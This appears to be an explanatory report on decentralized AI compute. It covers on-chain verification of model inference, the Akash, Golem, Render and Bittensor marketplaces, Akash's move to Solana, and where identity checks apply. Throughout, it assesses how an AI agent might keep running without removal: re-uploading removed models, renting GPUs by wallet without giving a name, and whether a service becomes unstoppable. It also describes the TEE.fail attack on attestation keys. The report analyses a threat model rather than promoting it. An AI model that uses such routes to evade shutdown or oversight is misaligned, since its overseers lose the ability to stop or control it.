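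DFINITY conceded after the incident that little would stop someone from uploading the removed content again. Creating a canister cost about 68 cents in May 2025. The 3.9-billion-parameter model takes up about 1 GB, so uploading it would require roughly 500 messages of 2 MiB each. An agent re-uploading the model would need a copy stored elsewhere, another machine to upload it and money for the new canister's computation.

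Blocking access to a canister is easier than removing it. DFINITY's *Path forward on leveraging boundary nodes for content filtering* set out a plan to let boundary node operators refuse traffic to particular canisters, so that a canister might be available in some countries but not others. The foundation described removal as a last line of defence and said it would propose raising the threshold for removal votes to 80 percent. At the time, DFINITY ran all the boundary nodes.

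On 3 December 2025, a faulty upgrade kept every boundary node from accepting connections for 28 minutes, according to *Post Mortem*. The subnets kept running normally, but users could not reach any of the services on them.

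## Can a blockchain check a computation it does not run?

When a host (the owner of an outside machine) runs a model, a blockchain can check the result in four ways. It can accept the result unless somebody challenges it, which is called optimistic checking. It can require the host to provide a mathematical proof or a TEE's signature, or it can have other hosts repeat some or all of the work. Some of these methods now work for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

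| Method | What the customer has to trust | Delay | Added cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | one honest challenger who has the model | hours to a week | 0.3 to 3 percent if nobody objects | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters |
| Proof | the mathematics and the software | a minute or more | about 40 to 95 times the inference | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion |
| TEE | the chip's maker and its physical security | almost none | small | any that fits the machine |
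| Repeating or sampling | that the checkers do not collude with the host | seconds to minutes | from 1 percent to several full runs | Llama-2-70B, 70 billion |

All four methods must identify the model without storing it on the chain. They usually use a commitment, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's parameters. Changing any parameter changes the fingerprint, so a contract can store the 32-byte fingerprint instead of 500 GB of parameters.

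### Challenging a result

In an optimistic scheme, the host puts down a deposit, runs the model and posts the answer. Anyone with the same model and input then has a fixed period to run it and post a different answer with their own deposit. If nobody does, the answer stands; otherwise, the contract has to determine which answer is right without running the model.

*Game of Coding* (2026), a paper on decentralized machine learning, explains that the contract only has to check the first step on which the two parties differ. Allen and colleagues describe how the contract finds that step. Each party keeps a fingerprint of its computer's memory after every step, and the contract compares the two fingerprints from the middle of the computation. If they match, the disagreement began later, so the contract next compares the fingerprints from the middle of the second half. If they differ, it compares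 those from the middle of the first half. It repeats this until it has narrowed the disagreement to one step, then runs that step itself and penalizes whoever was wrong. One token from the large example model takes about 64 billion operations, so the search takes about 36 comparisons. For a 500-token answer, it takes 45.

Keeping these fingerprints takes a lot of computation if the host has to update them whenever the program writes to memory. *Agatha*, an early design for neural networks by Zheng, Xie and colleagues, avoids this by dividing the computation into larger operations, such as matrix multiplications, that the host runs at normal speed. They tested it on Ethereum with three image-recognition networks, the largest of which, VGG16, has 138 million parameters. Agatha added 3.0 percent to the host's running time and was at least 602 times faster than earlier methods.

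An operation in a language model can be too large for a contract to run. Multiplying an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix by a list of inputs takes 67 million multiply-and-add steps, which would fill nine Ethereum blocks. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) therefore narrows a dispute to a layer, then to a matrix multiplication, and finally to a single operation that the chain can run. Multiplying one row of that matrix by the inputs takes about 66,000 gas. Sending the row and the inputs to the contract takes about 660,000 gas, which still fits in one transaction.

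Rounding differences between GPUs could make two honest parties disagree. *TAO* (2025) allows for this by accepting small deviations. Once the dispute is narrowed to one operation, a coordinator checks whether the deviation is within the largest rounding error the floating-point standard permits. Where that limit is too loose to catch cheating, a committee votes, so the customer must also trust the committee. TAO's software slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3 percent.

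Optimistic checking depends on at least one honest challenger who has the input, the model and enough GPUs to run it. Challengers earn nothing if hosts never cheat, so they may stop checking unless somebody pays them, and hosts could then cheat without being caught. Checking also involves a long wait. Arbitrum and Optimism, which use this method for ordinary transactions, allow about a week for challenges. A customer can read an answer immediately, but a contract that releases money based on that answer has to wait until the challenge period ends.

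### Proving a result

A proof removes the need for challengers and a waiting period. It relies on random tests, which can expose a false result with much less work than repeating the computation. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, describe a simple example called Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose a host says that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. The checker picks a list of random numbers, r, and tests whether

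(r × A) × B = r × C

Fully multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes n³ steps, but this test takes about 3n². When n is 8,192, the test takes less than a two-thousandth as many steps. If the random numbers come from a large enough range, a wrong C almost never passes.

Proof systems extend this idea to a whole model. The host runs an integer version of the model, records the intermediate values and publishes a commitment to the record. A hash of that commitment determines the random tests, so the host cannot tailor a false record to pass them. The host's responses to the tests make up the proof.

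People often call these "zero-knowledge" proofs, but Allen and colleagues point out that the term strictly applies only to proofs that hide the data behind them. A blockchain mainly needs proofs that are short and easy to check.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the output of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32.5-billion-parameter model, for a 4,096-token text. The proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, about 50 times as long as running the model, and cost 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The chance of a false proof passing is about 1 in 2^103. The proof covers an integer version of the model, which is somewhat less accurate than the original and agrees with it on the most likely next token only 86.3 percent of the time. The proof does not hide the model's parameters, so the system suits open-weight models.

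FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced in November, does hide them. It works with Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion per token. Merbaum and colleagues report that proving a single new token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds on an H100, and checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. Hosts can save time by batching requests. According to Solberg, 24 such prompts take 223 seconds together, or about nine seconds per proof. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the cost at 70 to 95 times that of ordinary inference.

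Smaller models are faster to prove. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving speeds of about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3.

Older estimates are much higher, and one of them seems to be a mistake. In January 2025, *TopLoc* (2025) put the time to prove a 2,000-token reply at about 23 days, with another 18 days to check it. These figures match 2,000 times 986 seconds and 2,000 times 803 seconds. Solberg lists 986 and 803 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system that proved a model with 13 billion parameters, but the first is a one-time setup and the second is the time to prove a whole text of 2,048 tokens. Proving the reply would therefore have taken about 13 minutes. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because it ran on a newer GPU.

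### Trusting the chip

A contract can check a result from a TEE by checking signatures. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a program starts inside the TEE, the hardware calculates the program's fingerprint and shields the program's memory from the machine's owner. The program creates its own signing key, and the chip issues an attestation, a signed statement that links this key to the fingerprint. The contract checks that the fingerprint matches the approved program's, then accepts any answer signed with the program's key. The fingerprint must also cover the model's parameters, because otherwise the owner could load a cheaper model into an approved program.

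Hardware attestation adds little cost and almost no delay because the GPU runs the model as usual. Its weakness is physical access to the hardware. NVIDIA's threat model for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which recovered an attestation key from an Intel server processor. They used a device that cost less than $1,000 to tap the connection between the processor and its memory. With such a key, the hardware's owner can falsely attest that code ran.

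This is a bigger problem on a decentralized marketplace than in a guarded data centre, because the provider keeps the machine at home or in a rented rack and can tamper with it undisturbed. The method also depends on the manufacturer, which can exclude a chip's owner by revoking the chip's certificate.

### Repeating some of the work

A contract can also pay several hosts to run the same computation and accept the answer that most of them return. Each host posts a hash of its answer and reveals the answer only after the others have posted theirs, which prevents copying. With three hosts, the work costs three times as much, and the check fails if two of them collude or secretly belong to the same person. Honest hosts can also round differently, so they need to use integer arithmetic or the contract needs to allow for small differences.

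Checking a finished text takes much less computing time than generating it. In *TopLoc*, the host saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values while it generates the text. A second host then runs the text through the same model and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint. The check can be up to 100 times faster than the original run because the second host has all the tokens from the start and can process them together.

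Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)*, reduce the cost further by checking only a sample. Whether sampling deters a dishonest host depends on how much the host stands to lose. If a check catches cheating with probability q, and the host gains g each time it gets away with it, cheating loses money on average when

deposit > g × (1 − q) / q

If a host saves one cent by using a cheaper model and one request in 100 is checked, the host must risk a deposit of more than 99 cents for cheating to be unprofitable. Rare checks are enough when deposits are large, but large deposits keep out GPU owners with little money.

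The checker can also sample parts of a single computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the host commits to a record of the whole run and then reveals only randomly chosen parts. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead requires proofs of randomly chosen layers, and reports one run with Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers. If the checker samples eight of them, it will almost certainly catch a host that swaps in a different model, because every layer would be wrong. It would miss tampering in a single layer 90% of the time.

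Customers can also check the computation themselves. In Merbaum and colleagues' method, the host does the matrix multiplications, while the customer's computer tests them at random and does the remaining steps. A laptop without a separate GPU could use Llama 4 this way at 7 to 15 tokens a second, with almost no extra work for the host. The method is not practical for a contract, which would have to do those remaining steps for every token.

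### The cost of one token

The table compares running Qwen2.5-32B, proving the result and checking it when the model writes one new token after a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. It uses the measurements in *Sable* and a GPU price of $2.50 an hour.

| Task | Where | Time or share of the network | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the token | one GPU | 1.3 seconds | 0.09 cents |
| Prove the result | one GPU | about 92 seconds | 6.4 cents |
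| Check the full proof | one processor core | 19 seconds | well under a cent |
| Check the full proof | Ethereum | at least 353 full blocks, 71 minutes | 21 billion gas |
| Check a compressed proof (projected) | Ethereum | 0.35 percent of one block | 210,000 gas, or 2 cents |
| Compute the token | Ethereum | 6.7 years of full blocks | 1.1 quadrillion gas |

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proving as the bottleneck and checking as needing little computation. That is true on an ordinary computer, but the full proof is still far too large to check on Ethereum. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and Ethereum charges about 40 gas per byte for transactions that are mostly data, so sending it would use 5.7 billion gas. Checking it also takes 4.2 million hash steps, which would use another 15.5 billion gas at roughly 3,700 gas each for the arithmetic alone.

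The solution is to compress the proof by generating a second proof that the first one has been checked. The second proof can be a few hundred bytes in a format such as Groth16, which Ethereum can check by performing a built-in cryptographic operation four times, at 181,000 gas. The base charge and the public inputs bring the total to about 210,000 gas. That would cost about 2 cents at the median gas price on 26 November 2026, and about $2.20 at the price a week later.

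Solberg has built only the hashing part of this compression and estimates that it would add about 5.5 seconds. Other systems produce short proofs directly but take longer. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, proved one pass through a network of 1.07 billion parameters, though not a language model. The proof was 98.8 KB, which would take about 4 million gas to send to Ethereum, but it took 35 minutes to generate on a 64-core server. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes proofs whose size does not depend on the model's number of layers.

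### Does checking make an AI service unstoppable?

People can still stop an AI service even if nobody can remove its contract and the contract accepts only correct answers from the model, because the contract only checks answers and hosts must produce them. Allen and colleagues distinguish integrity, which means that nobody has tampered with a result, from availability, which means that users can get a result at all. The methods above provide integrity. If every host refuses a job, the contract still has the customer's money and the model's fingerprint, but the customer gets no answer.

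Checking can even increase the dependence on hardware. An agent that uses one GPU-hour a day for inference would need roughly 40 to 50 more GPU-hours a day to prove everything with Sable. Sable's proof of the 4,096-token text from Qwen2.5-32B used 37 GiB of GPU memory and 101 GiB of main memory, and FlashProve needs about 260 GB of main memory, so many machines that can run a model cannot prove its output. Optimistic and redundant schemes need additional machines with copies of the model. A TEE requires particular chips, and the machine's owner can still switch it off.

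Checking a computation with a proof makes it easier to replace the host that runs it. Normally, a customer who pays a stranger in advance may get a bad answer, and a stranger who works first may not get paid. A contract can solve both problems by holding the payment and releasing it to whoever submits an answer with a valid proof. The two sides don't need to know each other, sign an agreement or build a reputation, so anyone with suitable hardware can take the job. If one host leaves, another can take the next job without negotiation.

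Access to more hosts can make a customer much more likely to get an answer. Suppose each host refuses a job with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. A customer who can try 10 hosts will fail to get an answer about 35 percent of the time, and with 50 hosts this falls to about 0.5 percent.

But refusals are often not independent. A new law, a sanctions list or a decision by a chip maker could lead many hosts to refuse at once, and adding more hosts of the same kind would then help much less. Each new host also needs a copy of the model, and the payment has to cover the proof as well as the inference.

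A proof is not worth its price for most of an agent's work. In the example above, a bad answer would waste 0.09 cents, while a proof would cost 6.4 cents. The agent could buy the same answer from three hosts for 0.27 cents and compare them, or stop using a host whose answers are poor. Proofs are more useful when a contract must act on an answer by itself, such as by releasing a large sum. An agent that only needs a model to think with depends much more on how many owners will rent it a GPU than on whether it can get a proof.

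## How do Akash, Golem, Render and Bittensor supply compute?

Akash rents out machines, Golem runs jobs that a customer has split into pieces, and Render mostly sells finished images. Bittensor issues new tokens to people who do the work required in each of its sub-markets. On all four networks, the computing runs on the providers' machines.

### An Akash lease from order to closure

Akash began as a marketplace for ordinary servers. Horn's *The Supercloud for AI Is Live* describes the 2023 upgrade that added GPUs, from data-centre chips such as the H100 to gaming cards. A tenant's program must be packaged in a container, which bundles it with the files and libraries it needs so that it runs the same way on any provider's machine.

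Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes each stage of a lease. A tenant who wants to run an open-weight model first writes a short file that lists the containers, the resources each one needs (processor, memory, storage and GPU), and the highest price the tenant will pay.

The tenant also needs ACT, a credit worth about one US dollar. Akash used to price leases in its own token, AKT, whose value could change a lot during a long lease. According to a governance proposal on Polkachu, a blockchain validator company's website, users now destroy AKT to create ACT at the current market price, and can later convert unused ACT back. Tenants can also buy ACT with a credit card through Akash's web console.

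The tenant then sends a transaction that creates the deployment and places a deposit of at least about 5 ACT in escrow, an on-chain account that holds the money until the provider earns it. The chain opens an order, which accepts bids for about five minutes. Providers' software monitors the chain and bids automatically on orders it can fill, usually within two minutes. Each bid is also a transaction, and its price cannot exceed the tenant's maximum. While a bid is open, the provider reserves the hardware and locks up some AKT.

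The tenant accepts a bid with another transaction, which creates the lease and fixes the price. The losing bidders release their hardware. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* suggests that tenants compare providers by price, location, features and past uptime. Providers describe their own machines, so some of that information is hard to trust. Overclock Labs' *Core Engineering* (2026), a funding proposal from the company that develops Akash, concedes that tenants had no trustworthy on-chain signal of a provider's quality or authenticity. The company has since built a system of verified tiers.

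The tenant and provider now have a lease, but nothing is running yet. The tenant sends the provider a manifest, a detailed description of the workload, over an encrypted web connection. The manifest stays off the chain because it can contain passwords for private containers and other secret settings, which anyone could read on the chain. By default, the provider's software closes the lease if no manifest arrives within five minutes, according to Akash Network's *Manifest Service*.

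The provider's cluster, a group of machines under common management software, downloads the containers and starts them, typically within a minute. The tenant gets a web address for the running program. By default, this address is on the provider's own domain, so users reach the program through the provider. The tenant also reads the program's logs directly from the provider.

Akash charges by the block and adds a block about every six seconds, or 600 an hour. A GPU at $2.50 an hour therefore costs about 0.0042 ACT per block, and the minimum deposit lasts two hours. Akash sends no warning when the balance runs low, so the tenant has to monitor it and add money in time. Some of Akash's price examples are wrong. For example, a table in *Providers & Leases* converts a bid of 0.0085 ACT per block to $9.18 a month, but the formula on the same page gives about $3,670.

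A lease ends when the tenant or provider closes it, or when the escrow runs out. If either side closes it early, the chain returns the unused deposit to the tenant. If the escrow runs out, the containers stop at once and the tenant has to start over with a new deployment.

| Step | Who acts | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the workload and set a maximum price | tenant | tenant's computer |
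| Create the deployment and fund the escrow | tenant | chain |
| Bid on the order | providers | chain |
| Accept a bid, which creates the lease | tenant | chain |
| Send the manifest | tenant | direct connection to the provider |
| Start and run the containers | provider | provider's cluster |
| Pay for each block | escrow account | chain |
| Use the program and read its logs | tenant and its users | direct connection to the provider |
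| Close the lease | tenant or provider, or automatic when the escrow is empty | chain |
| Stop the containers | provider | provider's cluster |

If an Akash provider's cluster loses power, the lease stays active and payments from escrow continue until someone closes the lease, because the blockchain's nodes cannot detect whether a container is running. Akash Network advises tenants to wait 15 to 30 minutes in case the provider recovers, then close the lease and deploy elsewhere. At $2.50 an hour, a 30-minute wait costs $1.25.

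During a lease, an Akash tenant can change the program's version, settings and start command, but not the hardware or the provider. Moving to another provider takes a new order, new bids and a new lease. Files on the old provider's disks do not move with the tenant, so the tenant needs a copy somewhere else. For users who need a dependable service, Akash Network recommends renting from several providers at once and directing traffic between them with an outside tool.

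### What a tenant can run on Akash

A container can hold almost any program, so a tenant can run a language model, an AI agent's software, or both. The limit is the hardware providers offer. The small example model fits on nearly any GPU, but the large one needs a server with eight H100s, which only some providers have.

In 2026, Overclock Labs added support for InfiniBand, a fast connection between machines in the same data centre, so that a tenant can spread one job over several servers. The same year, Akash Network invited people to contribute home computers through Homenode (*Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices*, 2026). These computers need an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, gaming GPUs with 24 and 32 GB of memory respectively. Holding the large example model's parameters would take 16 RTX 5090s, and home internet connections between them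 would be far too slow. Homenode therefore suits models that fit on a single card.

Overclock Labs also describes Akash as the first decentralized cloud with production-grade trusted execution environments (TEEs), which would prevent a provider from reading a tenant's data. The feature was live on one provider when the company asked for funding for that work in mid-2026.

Customers who do not want to manage a machine can send prompts to AkashML, a service that runs open-weight models on the marketplace and sells the generated text through an API. AkashML rents the machines and decides which models to offer, so customers depend on it as well as on the providers.

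### Golem's requestors and providers

On Golem, a provider's software publishes an offer listing the machine's hardware and prices. A customer, called a requestor, uses software that publishes a demand. The two programs then negotiate an agreement over a peer-to-peer network, without an order book on a blockchain.

The provider then starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the provider's system, using a disk image that the requestor chose. The requestor's script uploads files, sends commands and downloads the results. The provider's software sends running bills during the work and an invoice at the end, and the requestor's software pays in GLM, Golem's token. Payment is the only part of the process that happens on a blockchain, usually Polygon, which has much lower fees than Ethereum.

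Golem works best for jobs that split into many independent pieces. Its first version, in 2018, rendered images for the 3D program Blender. If an animation has 240 frames and each takes ten minutes to render, one machine would need 40 hours, but 40 machines could finish in about an hour. If one of them disappears, the requestor only has to send the frame it was rendering to another provider. Video conversion, tests of password strength and scientific simulations with many different settings can be split the same way.

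Some AI work fits this pattern too. A requestor with a million documents to classify could give each provider a small model and a share of the documents. At 8 bits per parameter, the small example model takes 40 seconds to upload over a connection of 100 megabits per second. The large one would take 11 hours, which is too long for a short task, and few providers could hold it.

Golem suits agents less well, because an agent runs for days, keeps its state between steps, and needs constant access to websites and other outside services. Golem supports long-running services and added GPU support in beta in 2024. But its virtual machines have no general internet access by default, because a stranger's program could otherwise send traffic from the provider's home IP address. A requestor has to ask for access to outside addresses, and providers decide which requests to accept. An agent could run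 its main program elsewhere and use Golem for heavy batch work.

### Render's job system

Render grew out of OctaneRender, a program made by the Los Angeles company OTOY that uses GPUs to turn 3D scenes into realistic images. Artists often need far more GPUs for a few days than they own, while other people's GPUs sit idle. OTOY created Render to connect the two groups and sold its first tokens in 2017.

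On Render, an artist exports a scene from a 3D program, uploads it and chooses a service level; faster service costs more. The job system assigns the frames to node operators, Render's name for providers, whose GPUs have enough memory for the scene. Their machines render the frames and return them with a watermark. When the artist approves the images, the system releases the payment and the clean files. Render measures work in OctaneBench hours, a GPU's score on OTOY's speed test multiplied by the hours it spends on the job, so that a fast card is paid more per hour than a slow one.

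Render relies on the artist's approval instead of the elaborate checks that a language model's output needs, because anyone can see whether a frame is black or noisy.

Render handles payments through a system it calls burn and mint. The network destroys the tokens that customers spend on jobs and issues new ones to node operators under a published schedule, both on the Solana blockchain. OTOY's software handles the scene files, frame assignment and rendering off-chain. The Render Network Foundation, a non-profit, has managed the token and its governance votes since 2023, but the network still depends on OTOY for much of its technology.

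Render's customers can't run a language model as a rendering job, because node operators run a fixed set of rendering programs and the customer supplies only a scene. Token holders therefore approved a separate network for AI and other general computing in 2025. This network, now called Dispersed, began with operators in the United States. It uses different software and takes different jobs, but operators earn the same token. Render's long history with artists is little evidence of how well it can serve AI customers, because almost all of that history concerns the older system.

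### Bittensor's scores and new tokens

Bittensor's blockchain supports many separate competitions called subnets, which are unrelated to the Internet Computer's subnets. The team that creates a subnet chooses the work and writes the software used to evaluate it. The providers, called miners, do the work. Validators send them tasks, evaluate the results and report scores to the chain, which issues new tokens based on those scores.

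The chain combines the scores by a method called Yuma Consensus. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners, and validators with more tokens at stake have more influence. For each miner, the chain finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake have matched or exceeded. It cuts any higher score down to this consensus level:

miner's total = sum over validators of s × min(w, c)

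Here s is a validator's share of the stake, w is the score it gave the miner, and c is the consensus level. A miner's share of the payment is its total divided by the sum of all miners' totals. Suppose three validators with 40, 35 and 25 percent of the stake give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Only 25 percent of the stake supports a score above 0.3, so c is 0.3. The score of 0.9 is lowered to 0.3, which makes the miner's total 0.26 instead of 0.41. A validator can therefore do little to raise a favored miner's payment unless others with enough stake also score that miner highly.

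Bittensor's scoring method measures agreement among validators, not the quality of the work. If validators with most of the stake collude or use a poor test, the chain still pays out based on their scores. Lazy validators can also copy others' scores without testing any miners. To make copying harder, a subnet can keep newly submitted scores hidden and reveal them later.

Bittensor miners earn most of their income from newly issued tokens. A scheduled halving in December 2025 cut issuance of TAO, the chain's main token, to half a TAO per 12-second block, or about 3,600 a day. Since February 2025 each subnet has also had its own token, and the standard split gives 41 percent of a subnet's new tokens to miners, 41 percent to validators and their backers, and 18 percent to the subnet's creator. A miner can earn money on a subnet with no customers as long as investors buy the tokens, while an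 Akash provider needs tenants to earn anything from leases.

What a customer can buy depends on the subnet. The Chutes subnet sells inference through an API. Customers send prompts and receive text from open-weight models running on miners' GPUs. Lium rents out the machines themselves, so customers can log in remotely and install whatever they like, much as they could with any cloud company. Other subnets produce financial forecasts, train models or store files, and don't sell general-purpose computing.

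Validators on an inference subnet must check whether a miner is running the promised model at an acceptable speed. On a rental subnet, they check that the advertised GPU exists and is available, but they can't judge what the tenant does with it.

An inference subnet returns a model's output but can't host an agent's own program and memory, so the agent still needs a server. A rented machine can hold the model, program and memory if it is large enough. In both cases, customers usually deal with a website or programming interface run by the subnet's team, not with the blockchain. The team acts much like an ordinary cloud company, taking payment from customers but passing the work to miners.

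### The four networks compared

| | Akash | Golem | Render | Bittensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer buys | time on a machine | tasks in a virtual machine | rendered frames, or general computing on Dispersed | depends on the subnet: model output, machine time or something else |
| What the chain records | orders, bids, leases and escrow | payments | token payments and rewards | stakes, scores and new tokens |
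| Where the work runs | provider's cluster | provider's virtual machine | node operator's GPU | miner's machine |
| How the provider gets paid | ACT from escrow, by the block | GLM, against bills | newly issued RENDER | mostly newly issued tokens |
| Can a general AI workload run? | yes | batch jobs, yes; agents, with difficulty | only on Dispersed | only on subnets that rent out machines |

Of the four, Akash is the most like an ordinary cloud service. It also uses its blockchain the most, so its plan to leave that chain is a good test of how much the service depends on a blockchain.

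### Akash's vote to move to Solana

Akash runs its own blockchain, built with Cosmos, a toolkit for creating separate chains. About 100 validators secure the chain for a single application. In October 2025, Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, announced that the network would leave this chain. He called Solana a "strong contender" to replace it, according to the cryptocurrency news outlet The Block.

In *Akash on Shared Security*, a request for proposals from December 2025, Akash Network asked other blockchains to provide its security for a fee that would depend on use. Akash argued that validators have to lock up large amounts of AKT that could otherwise support the marketplace, and that maintaining a blockchain takes constant engineering work that does nothing to improve the cloud service.

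Akash token holders voted on Proposal 346 from 26 October to 2 November 2026. It passed with 97.3 percent in favour on a turnout of 69.4 percent, according to Daodu (2026), in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*. Accounts of what they approved differ. Basis Desk's *Akash Network Approves 24-Month Migration to Solana* (2026), a summary of Akash's press release, reports that the marketplace, AkashML and Homenode will all move over 24 months. Daodu reports that the vote authorised only a version of AKT on Solana and a one-way portal where holders have two years to exchange their old tokens one for one. Daodu also reports that moving the marketplace requires a second proposal, which has no date.

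Daodu's account is more convincing because it separates the terms of the proposal from the larger plan. Akash Network's *Akash Announces Migration to Solana to Power the Next Generation* (2026) describes moving the whole marketplace to Solana. That is the company's aim, but voters have so far approved only one part of it. Before the marketplace moves, at least 25 providers are to try the new system on a test network for six weeks or more, and a 14-day rehearsal is to follow.

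Under the plan, providers would keep their GPU clusters, and tenants would still send manifests directly to them. The providers' software would read orders from Solana instead of Akash's chain, and the escrow would pay out on Solana. Osuri had described this division of labour years before in *Akash Partners with Solana to Bring Web-Scale Smart Contracts to Supercloud*, a post about a different project with Solana. He wrote that Akash used its blockchain for "provisioning and settlement", but "deployment happens off-chain".

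The blockchain does only a small share of the work, judging by the expected fees. Daodu reports that Akash projects its entire marketplace would pay 0.075 SOL a day on Solana. At $93 per SOL, that is about $7, less than the cost of renting one GPU for three hours at $2.50 an hour. It would cover at most 15,000 simple transactions at Solana's base fee of 0.000005 SOL per signature. If Solana's nodes ran the small example model themselves, that many transactions would produce about 21 tokens of text.

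Other networks have changed blockchains as well. Render moved its token from Ethereum to Solana in 2023 and continued its rendering service. Fluence, another GPU marketplace, gave up most of its on-chain functions in 2026, when it closed the chain it had built to handle deals, billing and proofs of capacity. Fluence (2026) explained that the chain had slowed development and that its AI customers cared about reliable hardware, "not whether marketplace logic lives on-chain". It moved its token to Ethereum and takes payment in ordinary money and in stablecoins, which are tokens that track the value of a currency.

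For these businesses, the blockchain is a ledger they can replace or largely do without while the machines keep running. It still has some value to its users, because Akash's escrow lets strangers trade without a company in the middle. A Fluence customer, by contrast, now has to trust Fluence to match the order, keep the accounts and pay the provider.

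## Do these networks check who their customers are?

Akash's blockchain accepts an order from any wallet with enough money, whoever owns it. Customers of Akash's own website log in with an email, Google or GitHub account and pay by card. Both groups rent the same machines. Golem and Bittensor also identify participants by cryptographic keys, while Render's customers have accounts with OTOY. It is not established whether the companies and teams that sell computing on those three networks currently verify anyone's identity.

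### Four places where a check can sit

A network's protocol could include an identity check. Nodes can't inspect a passport, but besides checking the signature and balance, they could require a credential signed by someone who has inspected one. Akash has designed such a requirement for providers, but not for tenants.

A company that runs a website can ask its users for any information it wants, because it controls their accounts. Its rules don't apply to customers who deal with the network directly.

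An individual provider learns the tenant's wallet address from the order and can decline to bid for a wallet it doesn't recognize.

The last place where customers can be checked is the exchange or card processor where ordinary money enters. Anti-money-laundering laws in the United States and the European Union require cryptocurrency exchanges to verify their customers. Kraken also has separate *Terms of Service* for residents of Canada and the European Economic Area, so it needs to know where each customer lives. An exchange can identify the buyer of a token, but it plays no part in what the buyer later rents.

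Even if a network's protocol requires no know-your-customer (KYC) checks, its customers may be checked elsewhere. For example, a tenant could buy AKT, Akash's token, on an exchange that verifies identities, then rent a GPU directly from the chain without giving Akash a name. The chain publishes each lease under the tenant's wallet address, which is a pseudonym, and the exchange has a record of sending the tokens to that wallet. An investigator with access to the exchange's records could therefore identify the tenant.

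When a customer pays by card, Akash's website has the customer's login, and the payment company Stripe handles the card. The provider sees only the address of a wallet that the website manages for the customer.

### Akash's wallet route and its website

Until May 2026, Akash Console, the network's main website, served both customers who paid by card and those who paid from a wallet. Akash Network's *Console Split*, a proposal from April 2026 that is now final, divided it into two applications. The hosted application kept the name Console and accepts only card payments. Console Air, an open-source program that users can run on their own computers, accepts only wallet payments. It has no email sign-up, and the proposal describes it as having "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain".

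The hosted site stopped supporting customers' own wallets on 18 May, according to Beauchamp's *Introducing Console Air*. Existing leases continued because the change affected only the websites. Akash Network's *Deploy with Console Air* lists what a wallet user needs: the Keplr wallet program, at least 1 AKT and a running copy of Console Air. The list doesn't include a name or email address.

Before the split, over 85 percent of spending through the Console came from card customers, who had registered an account and a payment card with the company. The figure excludes tenants who use the command line or their own software, so the share for the whole network could be lower.

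The company has also begun to keep more information about these customers. The Console used to store the description of each deployment in the customer's browser. Akash Network's *Akash Roadmap* lists a project, completed on 15 November 2026, to make the company's database the main record instead. According to the roadmap, this became possible because every Console user now has "a stable server-side identity". This identity is an account without a verified legal name, but it lets the company link a login to the workloads it started.

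The rules for Akash's free trial have changed repeatedly. The trial once gave $10 of credit without requiring a card. Akash Network's *Trial Deployment* advertised "No personal info, no crypto required", with a limit of one trial per browser. Akash Network's *Console* (2025) describes a stricter version, completed that November. To receive $100 of credit, customers had to sign up and enter a valid card, which Akash would not charge. Akash closed deployments after 24 hours, partly because earlier trial users had been tying up machines that new users needed.

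By mid-2026 the credit had fallen to $1, and Akash's instructions were inconsistent about whether new users needed a card. Akash Network's *Quick Start*, as of July, requires only an email address or a Google or GitHub account. As of August, *Getting Started* requires a card "For identity verification only", but the *Console Onboarding Guide* says that no card is necessary to start. The onboarding guide is probably right, since it describes each sign-up screen and agrees with the quick start. The card requirement may be left over from the 2025 rules.

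Even where Akash asks for a card, the card does little to verify the customer's identity. A valid card shows that a bank has accepted somebody as a customer, but it doesn't give Akash the identity documents the bank holds or prove that the person using the card is the cardholder.

The requirements increase with the power of the hardware. According to the quick start, trial customers can use GPUs up to the RTX 3090, a gaming model from 2020, but the onboarding guide limits them to ordinary processors. Under both, customers must add funds to use anything larger, which requires a payment card on the hosted Console. Agent Zero, an AI agent program offered as one of the three starter templates, costs an estimated $3.41 a month and needs no GPU of its own. A chatbot running Llama 3.1 8B costs about $1.50 an hour and requires a paid account.

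Akash Network's *Billing & Credits*, from September 2025, also lists bank transfer, Amazon Pay and Cash App, and requires customers to verify an email address before adding funds. The April 2026 proposal restricts the Console to credit cards, so some of those options may no longer be available.

People can also use a model on Akash without renting a machine. AkashChat, a chatbot service, permits anonymous use but limits requests from each IP address, according to Akash Network's *Terms of Service* (2025). The terms prohibit malware, harassment and automated abuse, and Akash reserves the right to review content. To save chats online, users must create an account and agree to receive marketing emails.

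Decentralized Cloud Foundation's *Privacy Policy*, in force since January 2023, covers Akash's public website and provides for some verified users to submit a tax number, address and telephone number. This rule appears to apply to people the foundation pays, not to tenants, because the policy names two American tax forms, the 1099-MISC and the W-8BEN, which people fill in or receive when somebody pays them.

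### What an Akash provider can check

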